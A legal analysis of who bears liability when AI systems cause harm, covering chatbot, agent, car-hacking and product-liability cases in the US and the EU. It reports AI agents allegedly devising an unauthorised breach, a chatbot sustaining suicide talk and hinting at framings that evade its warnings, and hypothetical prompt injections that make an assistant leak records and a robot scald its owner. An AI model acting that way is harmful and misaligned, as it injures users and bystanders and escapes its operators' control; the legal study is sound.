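In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the site made clear that this was wrong, and the airline refused a refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online.

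In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$812 including interest and fees.

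The decision does not bind any court. The case was also easy, because Air Canada used the chatbot to answer customers' questions and it answered one wrongly. A company whose agent acts well outside its task could argue that its case is different. Still, the tribunal's reasoning would apply if the wholesaler's email assistant misquoted a price to a customer, and the wholesaler could not avoid responsibility by saying that the assistant had written the email.

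California has gone further with Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers users as well as makers, so neither the wholesaler nor the software company could use this defence if the wholesaler's customers sued over their leaked records.

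LASST relies on this section in its suit against OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted alone. But it only removes that defence, so LASST must still prove everything the computer crime statute requires, including knowledge. OpenAI can deny knowing about the access without blaming the agents.

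LASST seems aware of this difficulty. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to the summary in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Calling the AI rogue helps LASST here, because a company that knew its agents were rogue and kept them running cannot easily claim to have been surprised. LASST may also have trouble showing that it has a right to sue, since the computer crime statute gives a civil claim to the owners and lessees of the affected computers and data.

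Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that other people were partly at fault. The foreseeability defence could cause difficulty, because much of the evidence for it would also show that the AI acted by itself. Suppose OpenAI showed a jury the agents' written reasoning to prove that they had devised the attack without human help. A judge would have to allow this as evidence that the attack was hard to foresee, while telling the jury that the agents' independence was no excuse.

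Comparative fault may matter more in practice. This rule lets a court divide responsibility among several parties. The software company could argue that most of the blame for the wholesaler's leak belongs to the stranger who wrote the hidden instructions, and some to the wholesaler for giving the assistant access to the whole database. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault if Hugging Face carelessly exposed the credentials that the agents found.

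## Does blaming the user defeat a claim that the AI was badly designed?

Even where a company cannot blame its AI, as in California under AB 316, it can still argue that the customer misused the product. This misuse defence can defeat a product liability claim if the maker had no reason to expect the misuse. If the maker should have expected it, the defence usually reduces the damages instead.

### How US courts test a design

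Product liability is mostly state law, so the tests vary. California's come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which a construction worker was injured while operating a loader on a slope. The state's Supreme Court held that a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In weighing the two, jurors consider how likely and how serious the danger was, whether a safer alternative was feasible, how much it would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product.

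Many other states leave the burden of proof on the claimant. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, requires the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015 and kept the consumer expectations test.

Neither test is easy to apply to a chatbot. California allows the consumer expectations test only where jurors know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Most jurors would say that a chatbot should not encourage a child to commit suicide, but few know how reliable its safeguards can be over months of conversation. Under the second test, a family might propose a chatbot that ends any conversation in which a user describes a suicide plan. The maker could answer that this would cut people off when they most need a reply. The jury would need experts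 and test results to decide who is right.

### Misuse that the maker should have expected

The trial judge in *Barker* told jurors to ask whether the loader was safe for its "intended use". The California Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because jurors might excuse the maker when an injury came from a use it did not intend but could have foreseen. The state's standard jury instructions now require a maker who blames misuse to prove that the misuse was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable.

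Misuse can be reckless and still be foreseeable. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver was driving a Mercury Cougar at over 100 miles per hour when a tyre failed. The Fifth Circuit upheld Ford's liability for not warning that the tyres were unsafe at such speeds, because Ford had promoted the car's performance and could expect some buyers to use that performance.

A user's foreseeable carelessness can still reduce the damages. In California, a claimant who was 67% at fault recovers 33% of the damages. Florida used to have the same rule, but since 2023 a claimant who is more than half at fault has generally recovered nothing. Blaming the user can therefore completely defeat the user's own claim in Florida, even if the maker should have foreseen the misuse. If the user has died, the user's share of the fault generally counts against the family's claim.

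The software company would struggle to establish the full defence by blaming the clerk who told the wholesaler's email assistant to clear the inbox, since that is what the product is for. A warning in the manual against broad instructions might persuade a jury to assign some fault to the wholesaler, but it would also show that the software company knew customers gave such instructions.

### How a jury divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

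In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had looked away from the road and pressed the accelerator, overriding the automatic speed control. McGee had accepted some of the blame and settled with the claimants separately. The claimants argued that Tesla should not have let Autopilot operate on roads it was not designed for, that the system did too little to check that drivers were watching the road, and that Tesla's marketing had encouraged people to trust Autopilot too much. On this view, driver inattention was a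 danger that a better design would have guarded against.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the claimants' losses at $129 million and added punitive damages against Tesla.

| Part of the verdict | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the claimants' losses | $129 million |
| McGee's 67% share, which Tesla does not owe | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million |
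| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total Tesla owes | $242.6 million |

Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so blaming McGee saved Tesla about $86 million. It did not reduce the punitive damages in the same way, because juries award these for the defendant's own conduct. Tesla argued that a cap limited them to three times its share of the compensation, which would have cut its total to about $170 million. The claimants replied that the cap was three times the full $129 million in compensation, well above the $200 million in punitive damages.

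In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial and left the full award in place. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

The claimants in *Benavides* were bystanders, and nobody suggested they had misused anything. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, the same 67% share of fault would have reduced McGee's damages. Under Florida's current rule, McGee would have recovered nothing.

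### Is a chatbot a product?

A car is clearly a product, but a company that offers a chatbot can argue that strict product liability does not apply because the chatbot is a service or because its answers are ideas.

The case law on books gives this argument some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. Chatbots have something in common with both books and charts.

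*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent ruling on this question involving a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it, so Garcia could complain, for example, that the app did not check its users' ages. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

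The distinction between an app and its expression can be hard to apply. An age check is clearly part of the app, and a single cruel sentence looks like expression. A tendency to agree with whatever a user says falls between the two, because the developer produces it through training but users encounter it only as words.

In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and similar ones in other states on undisclosed terms. No appeals court will review Judge Conway's reasoning, and it does not bind other judges. But the classification matters more than most labels in this field. If a chatbot is not a product, the claimant loses the strict liability claim regardless of the chatbot's safeguards and has to rely on negligence or a consumer protection statute.

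### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in San Francisco that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, over the design and the failure to warn, and two are for negligence on the same grounds. The others are a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a wrongful death claim and a survival action, which lets the family pursue claims Adam could have brought himself.

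Adam's parents called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned the subject 1,275 times. These numbers help their case because they suggest that OpenAI's software could detect the danger and that the chatbot kept the subject going.

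OpenAI responded in November 2025 by attributing the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. It cited its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's lawyers also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings.

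Of the five labels in that quotation, "unforeseeable" matters most, because a use can be unintended, improper and against OpenAI's terms and still be one that the company should have expected. "Unauthorised" here means in breach of those terms, not unauthorised in the sense used in hacking law. A court may treat the breach as evidence of Adam's fault without treating it as a complete defence.

OpenAI will also struggle to show that it could not have foreseen the use. It prohibits using ChatGPT for self-harm, so it has presumably considered the possibility. The 100 referrals suggest that OpenAI tried to protect Adam, but also that ChatGPT detected danger in many of his messages and then continued the conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Teenagers who want an answer are likely to rephrase a question,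 and the family says that ChatGPT itself had indicated what sort of framing would work.

OpenAI has a better argument on causation. The company says that Adam had struggled with suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. It has also given the court the full transcripts under seal because it says the complaint quotes them selectively. Courts have often treated suicide as an intervening cause, although less readily when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases will be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts.

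The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). He is arguing that the alleged misuse was ordinary use. The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite concerns that it flattered users. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI developer had described the model as "insufficiently aligned". That description would help the family in front of a jury because it places the fault in the model rather than the user.

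If the jury found Adam partly at fault, that would reduce the damages but not end the case. The jury would judge him against a reasonably careful 16-year-old, not against an adult who had read the terms.

No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. In June 2026 a California court consolidated 12 product liability cases against OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. By 1 December the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A ruling there on whether ChatGPT is a product, or on what counts as foreseeable use, could affect many families.

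### Defect or deception in the states' lawsuits

State governments suing over AI chatbots have described them in two ways, as defective and as deceptive. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies in early 2026 was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, pleading both defect and deception.

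The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices under the state's consumer protection statute. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a defendant on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation.

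In its design count, Florida relies on every available test for a defect. The state alleges that ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have adopted a safer design. It anticipates the misuse defence by referring to use "in a manner reasonably foreseen by Defendants", and its failure-to-warn count expressly includes unintended uses.

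The weakest part of Florida's claim is its alternative design. Florida proposes a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" described elsewhere in the complaint, but does not explain how it would work. The state also says that OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams, which may be evidence of carelessness but does not describe a different design. Florida may not need an alternative, given its Supreme Court's 2015 decision, but a jury weighing risks against benefits would probably want to hear about one. The state also has to explain why it can recover damages for its residents' injuries under a body of law that people normally use to recover for their own injuries.

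On 14 October eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These are mainly deception cases. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas relies on two statutes, one on deceptive trade practices and one on children's privacy. Iowa, Kansas and West Virginia also rely on consumer protection laws, according to *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026).

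None of the eight appears to have made strict liability for a defective product a main part of its case. Nebraska comes closest to a design claim because it also invokes its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which covers how companies build online services for children. Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Montana adds claims under its privacy law.

Pleading deception makes the user's conduct much less important. As in California's suit, the question is whether OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, rather than how any particular teenager used ChatGPT. *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026) lists some of these statements, including that the chatbot could offer reliable medical advice and do the work of "a team of PhD-level experts". OpenAI's terms are still relevant because a clear warning can correct a misleading impression, but the company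 cannot easily rely on such a warning if its advertisements suggested the opposite. Florida alleges that the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT could be wrong.

The user's conduct becomes relevant again when a state alleges an unfair practice instead of a deceptive one. Florida has pleaded that consumers "could not reasonably have avoided" the harm, a requirement Florida courts have applied in unfairness cases. OpenAI could reply that parents could have supervised their children, or that users could have followed its terms.

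Deception claims also let states seek large penalties without proving individual injuries. Florida seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Arkansas seeks the same, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). It did not blame the user, as it had in Adam Raine's case. A company has less reason to blame its customers when a government is suing on behalf of all of them.

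### When the user harms someone else

Users can also harm people who never used the product. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT beforehand, including some about his gun and when the student union was busiest, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

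This is a stronger argument than the one about Adam Raine, who wrote about suicide openly and often. Many people ask about guns or about when a building is busy, and a maker could not reasonably treat them all as murderers. The widow's case depends partly on whether the questions, taken together, should have alarmed OpenAI. A victim's family might also argue that the company could foresee that some user would plan a murder, even if it could not know in advance which one.

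Blaming users is harder to defend in the case of the sexualised images that people made with Grok. In late December 2025, Musk's social network X gave users an easy way to edit other people's photographs with Grok. Many asked it to undress women, and some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

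X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In mid-January Musk wrote that Grok made images only when users requested them, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, in which case the company would fix "the bug". His explanation combined user misuse, hacking and a defect.

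The hacking label fits these events badly, because many users asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini and it did so without a jailbreak.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleged that Grok had made sexual images of her, including from a photograph taken when she was 14, and that it continued after she objected. Her lawyer called Grok a public nuisance and a product that was not reasonably safe. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that she had agreed in its terms of service to bring any claim there. Other women and three teenagers from Tennessee brought proposed class actions in California.

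A misuse defence would face serious problems in these cases. xAI had already offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content, and other companies' tools had been used to undress people for years, so xAI could hardly call the requests unforeseeable. A safer alternative also seems to have existed, because X announced in January that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Federal courts do not let claimants use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but claimants can use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the maker denies that.

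As in *Benavides*, the victims did not misuse the product themselves, so misuse is not a ground for reducing their damages. Jurors might still assign most of the fault to the users, who acted deliberately, whereas McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, was only careless. In a state where each wrongdoer pays only its own share, a victim could then have to try to collect most of her damages from the person behind an anonymous account. The terms of service that xAI invoked against St. Clair should at least not bind someone who never used X or Grok.

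The type of harm may be a bigger obstacle to the claimants' case in strict liability, as it would be for the wholesaler whose records were leaked. These victims mainly suffered distress, humiliation and a loss of privacy. A court could accept that Grok was badly designed but still reject strict liability, leaving them to sue in negligence or under privacy law.

### Why claimants plead design: Section 230

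The design label also matters under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. Companies have used this law to defeat many claims before any evidence came out.

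Claimants can sometimes avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a car crash alleged that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously fast. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply, because the parents were suing Snap for what it had built and not for anything a user had published. Snap could have changed the filter without monitoring users' posts.

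However, a claim can still fail when the complaint calls it a design claim. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a man who had joined the dating app at 15 and was raped by adults he met there alleged that its design was defective. The same court held that Section 230 barred the claim because it really concerned Grindr's role in passing on users' communications. The judges looked at what the company would have had to do differently.

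AI companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than social networks do. The statute does not protect a service from liability for information it helped create, and a chatbot composes its own replies. OpenAI nevertheless invoked Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' complaint. xAI could argue that the user supplied the photograph and the idea, but Grok still made the picture. *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) suggests that the law may be becoming less favorable to technology companies.

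Design claims also help plaintiffs answer First Amendment defenses, because a parent who objects to the lack of an age check is not asking a court to punish anyone for expressing an idea. But this approach makes the most disturbing evidence, which is usually what the chatbot wrote, harder to use. The family's lawyers have to present those words as the result of a design choice, such as training a model to please its users, without asking the jury to hold the company liable for the words alone.

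## Does an outsider's attack relieve the maker of a vulnerable AI product?

An outsider's attack does not necessarily relieve the maker of liability. A maker that cannot blame the machine or the customer may say, often truthfully, that a criminal tricked its product or that hackers got into its own systems. US courts ask whether the maker should have designed against that kind of crime. Under a new EU directive, the maker of a defective product owes the victim full compensation even if a criminal also contributed to the harm.

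### When a crime breaks the causal link

US law does not usually require people to protect strangers from crime. A hotel owes its guests some protection because of its special relationship with them, but a manufacturer has no such relationship with most of the people its product might hurt. The manufacturer must still design the product with care. Under the American Law Institute's 1965 restatement of tort law, which many courts follow, a crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a hotel leaves keys on an unattended desk.

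A crime can still relieve the maker of liability if it has too little to do with any fault in the product. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing, arguing that they should have sold something harder to turn into explosives. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal.

A maker can also avoid liability for a foreseeable crime by taking reasonable precautions. In 1986 a New York woman died after taking Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson had reason to foresee such a crime, because a poisoner had killed seven people around Chicago in the same way in 1982. But the company had since added several seals to the packaging. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal judge held that the packaging was reasonably safe, even though a determined poisoner could get past it.

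*Elsroth* is useful to AI developers because no known technique stops prompt injection completely. A developer that cited it would have to show that it had added safeguards equivalent to the seals.

### Vulnerable cars that nobody attacked

Cars are the closest precedent for AI products that outsiders can take over. In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp*, owners sued Toyota and other carmakers because hackers could, in principle, seize control of their cars' computers. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. By then the owners seemed to have abandoned the argument that the risk of hacking was itself an injury, according to a footnote in the ruling (FindLaw, 2017). They argued only that they had lost money, and the court did not think their complaint supported this.

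*Flynn v. FCA* arose from a 2015 demonstration in which two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a Wired journalist was driving it. FCA, the Jeep's maker, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and patched the software. Four people sued FCA and Harman, the maker of the infotainment system, on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased an affected vehicle. They said they would have paid less if they had known about the vulnerability.

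The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the owners' case in July 2022. According to Justia's summary of *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), nobody had successfully hacked any other vehicle, and federal regulators had found that the patch eliminated the vulnerability. The owners lacked standing because they had not shown the concrete injury needed to sue in federal court. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* (2022) stresses that the owners had offered no evidence that the vulnerability had harmed them, even though both sides had already exchanged evidence.

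Neither court decided who pays when a hacker causes a crash. The cases show that alleging that a product is vulnerable is seldom enough for a claim. If the stranger had never written to the wholesaler, the wholesaler could not have sued over how easy its email assistant was to trick unless it could prove that it had overpaid for the assistant.

### Cars that thieves could start with a USB cable

Hyundai and Kia faced claims over actual crimes. Many of the cars they sold in the US between 2011 and 2022 lacked an engine immobiliser, a device that stops a car from starting without the right key. Thieves found they could start these cars with a screwdriver and a USB cable. Dechert traces the wave of thefts to late 2020, when teenagers calling themselves the "Kia Boyz" posted instructions on social media.

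Cities sued the companies' US subsidiaries for negligence because the thefts had cost the cities money. The companies replied that they had no special relationship with the cities and so no duty to protect them from criminals. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument under Wisconsin and Ohio law in *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025). In Wisconsin everyone owes a duty of ordinary care to people they might foreseeably harm, and the lack of a special relationship removes only a heightened duty. Ohio's Supreme Court had already let Cincinnati sue gun makers on a similar theory. The Ninth Circuit held that a duty to design cars reasonably is different from a duty to protect cities from thieves.

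Judge Bade dissented because she thought federal law overrode the claims. A federal standard requires cars to have some protection against theft but lets manufacturers choose the method, and the cities were in effect demanding immobilisers. The majority declined to consider this point. An AI developer could use the argument only if a federal safety standard gave it a similar choice.

The cities' victory was limited because the ruling is not a precedent and came before they had proved anything. Earlier that month, the trial judge had held that Ohio's product liability statute barred five Ohio cities' negligence claims (Patti, 2025, *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia*). The legal category therefore mattered a great deal in Ohio, though for reasons unrelated to whether thieves or the carmakers were to blame. In August, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the companies'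 appeal (Curley, 2025, *Hyundai, Kia Can't Get Rehearing On Cities' Car Theft MDL*).

New York could have produced a stronger precedent. Its law generally imposes no duty to prevent other people's crimes, with limited exceptions. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Seeks New York Court of Appeals’ Guidance* notes that no controlling precedent settled whether an exception covered these cities. The Ninth Circuit referred the question to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, which accepted it in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the judges not to base a duty solely on foreseeability. This is a reasonable worry, since a maker of kitchen knives can foresee stabbings but has no known way to make a useful knife that can't injure people. Hyundai and Kia, however, had a safeguard available, because they fitted immobilisers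 as standard to the same models in Canada. The Chamber lists the case as settled on 3 April 2026, so the question remains open in New York.

The companies have also settled with car owners and state governments:

- In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a $145 million settlement with owners, according to Clough (2026), in *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*. The companies' lawyers, in Quinn Emanuel's *Unanimous Ninth Circuit Win in “Kia Boyz” Class Action* (2026), value the deal at over $275 million and point out that their clients did not admit liability.
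- In December 2025 the companies agreed with 36 attorneys general to put immobilisers or equivalent technology in future vehicles, as Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Reach Settlement With State AGs Over Car Theft Wave* (2025) reported. They also agreed to offer better anti-theft hardware for existing cars. Dura (2025), in *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus*, describes the likely cost of the repairs.

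In the latest ruling, on 14 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit revived claims by about 200 insurers against the Korean parent companies, according to *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (Santiago, 2026). The insurers want to recover what they paid for stolen and damaged cars. The court decided only that they had plausibly alleged that courts in California have jurisdiction over the parents, and it left one part of that question to the trial judge. But it counted the decision to sell cars in the United States without immobilisers as part of the companies' connection with California.

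No court appears to have held Hyundai or Kia liable for the thefts after a trial, but the companies are paying for much of the repair work even though thieves committed the crimes. Claimants who blame an AI developer for prompt injection will probably rely on the comparison with Hyundai and Kia, especially if the developer left out a safeguard that it used elsewhere.

### The EU's answer

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither set of rules, and the EU corrected the date in May.

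The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and software counts as a product under Article 4. Manufacturers of commercial software, at least, therefore cannot argue, as Character Technologies did in Florida, that their software is not a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after the sale, and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". Weak protection against attackers can therefore make a product defective.

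Under Article 13, the maker's liability stays the same if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, but a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. The preamble, in the copy from the Council of the European Union, gives an example of each: a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, and an owner who negligently fails to install an update. The 1985 directive contained a similar rule about third parties, but the rule matters more now that the law plainly covers software, which outsiders can attack remotely.

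A maker in the EU therefore gains little by saying that hackers exploited a flaw in its product, but showing that the owner was careless may still help. Article 15 bars the maker from using its terms of service to limit what it owes an injured person.

The directive would not help the wholesaler, because it compensates only natural persons, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. The stranger copied business records and left them intact. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. Victims with other losses have to rely on contract law, data protection law or national rules on negligence.

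Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October, which brings the total to at least four. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

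The delay matters because a person generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. Someone injured in a country that has missed the deadline may have to use the old national law, although the courts there must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

### A home robot and a poisoned recipe

Suppose a home robot looks up a soup recipe on the web to make dinner for its owner. A stranger has hidden an instruction on the page that tells any robot reading it to empty the pot over the nearest person. The robot obeys, and the owner is seriously burned.

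In the US, the owner could sue the maker for negligence and defective design. The robot is clearly a product and the burns are a bodily injury, so the owner avoids the problems that a chatbot's user or the wholesaler might have. A safer alternative design might be a robot that does not tip hot liquid near a person, whatever instructions a web page contains.

The maker would argue that the stranger's crime broke the causal link. That argument would probably fail, since letting strangers' text control a robot is dangerous largely because some strangers are malicious. The maker might do better by asking the jury to assign most of the fault to the stranger, who may be impossible to find.

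States differ on whether an outsider's attack reduces what the maker pays. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California appeals court let a bar pay only its share of the damages for pain and suffering after an attack in its car park, although California defendants remain liable for all of a victim's financial losses. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a Walmart car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that a business that negligently fails to guard against a crime cannot reduce its liability by blaming the criminal. Florida changed this rule for property owners in 2023, but apparently not for manufacturers.

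Suppose the owner's medical bills and lost pay total 200,000, and pain and suffering is valued at 300,000, in any currency. A court finds the maker negligent. If the law allowed fault to be divided, the court would assign 30% to the maker and 70% to the stranger.

| Where the owner sues | How the law treats the stranger's share | What the maker owes |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The maker pays only its own share | 150,000 |
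| California | The maker pays all the financial losses but only its own share of the rest | 290,000 |
| Florida, if courts apply *Merrill Crossings* to products | The stranger's share does not count | 500,000 |
| EU, under the new directive | The stranger's share does not count | 500,000, if national law values the pain and suffering the same way |

In the EU, the owner would not have to prove negligence. A court must presume a defect if the owner shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Pouring soup over someone while making dinner looks like an obvious malfunction, but the maker could try to rebut the presumption.

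The directive excuses makers if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence. The defence would probably not help here, because prompt injection is well known. The maker could instead argue, perhaps rightly, that people are not entitled to expect a robot to resist every trick, but they are surely entitled to expect some limit on what a tricked robot does with boiling soup.

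If another company supplied the robot's language model, the owner could sue that company too, provided the model was defective and made the robot defective. That company could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the robot's design, for example because the robot's maker had let the model control the robot's arms without any independent safety check.

The owner's conduct could still matter in both systems. If the maker had issued an update that blocked such instructions and the owner had carelessly ignored it, a court could reduce the compensation. If the maker had issued no update but was still able to, it could not escape liability in the EU by showing that the attack became possible only after the sale. The directive does not oblige makers to provide updates, but Prighter's *Recital 31*, which reproduces part of the preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, confirms that a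 lack of security updates could lead to product liability if it causes damage.

The maker might have a better defense if the stranger had broken into its servers and sent the instruction to every robot as a software update. US strict liability generally requires the defect to have existed when the product left the maker, so the maker could argue, by comparison with Johnson & Johnson, that the defect was introduced later. The owner could reply that the robot was defective from the start because it did not check whether updates were genuine, or could sue the maker for negligence in securing its servers.

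In the EU, a maker remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from software within its control. This includes updates that the maker supplies or authorises, but it neither supplies nor authorises a hacker's update. The directive also defines control to include the ability to supply updates, so a court might still hold the maker responsible. The owner would have a simpler argument if the robot had accepted the false update because of a weakness that existed when it went on sale. The hacker's exploitation of that weakness would not reduce the maker's liability.

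## What happens to a reported weakness that the vendor calls social engineering?

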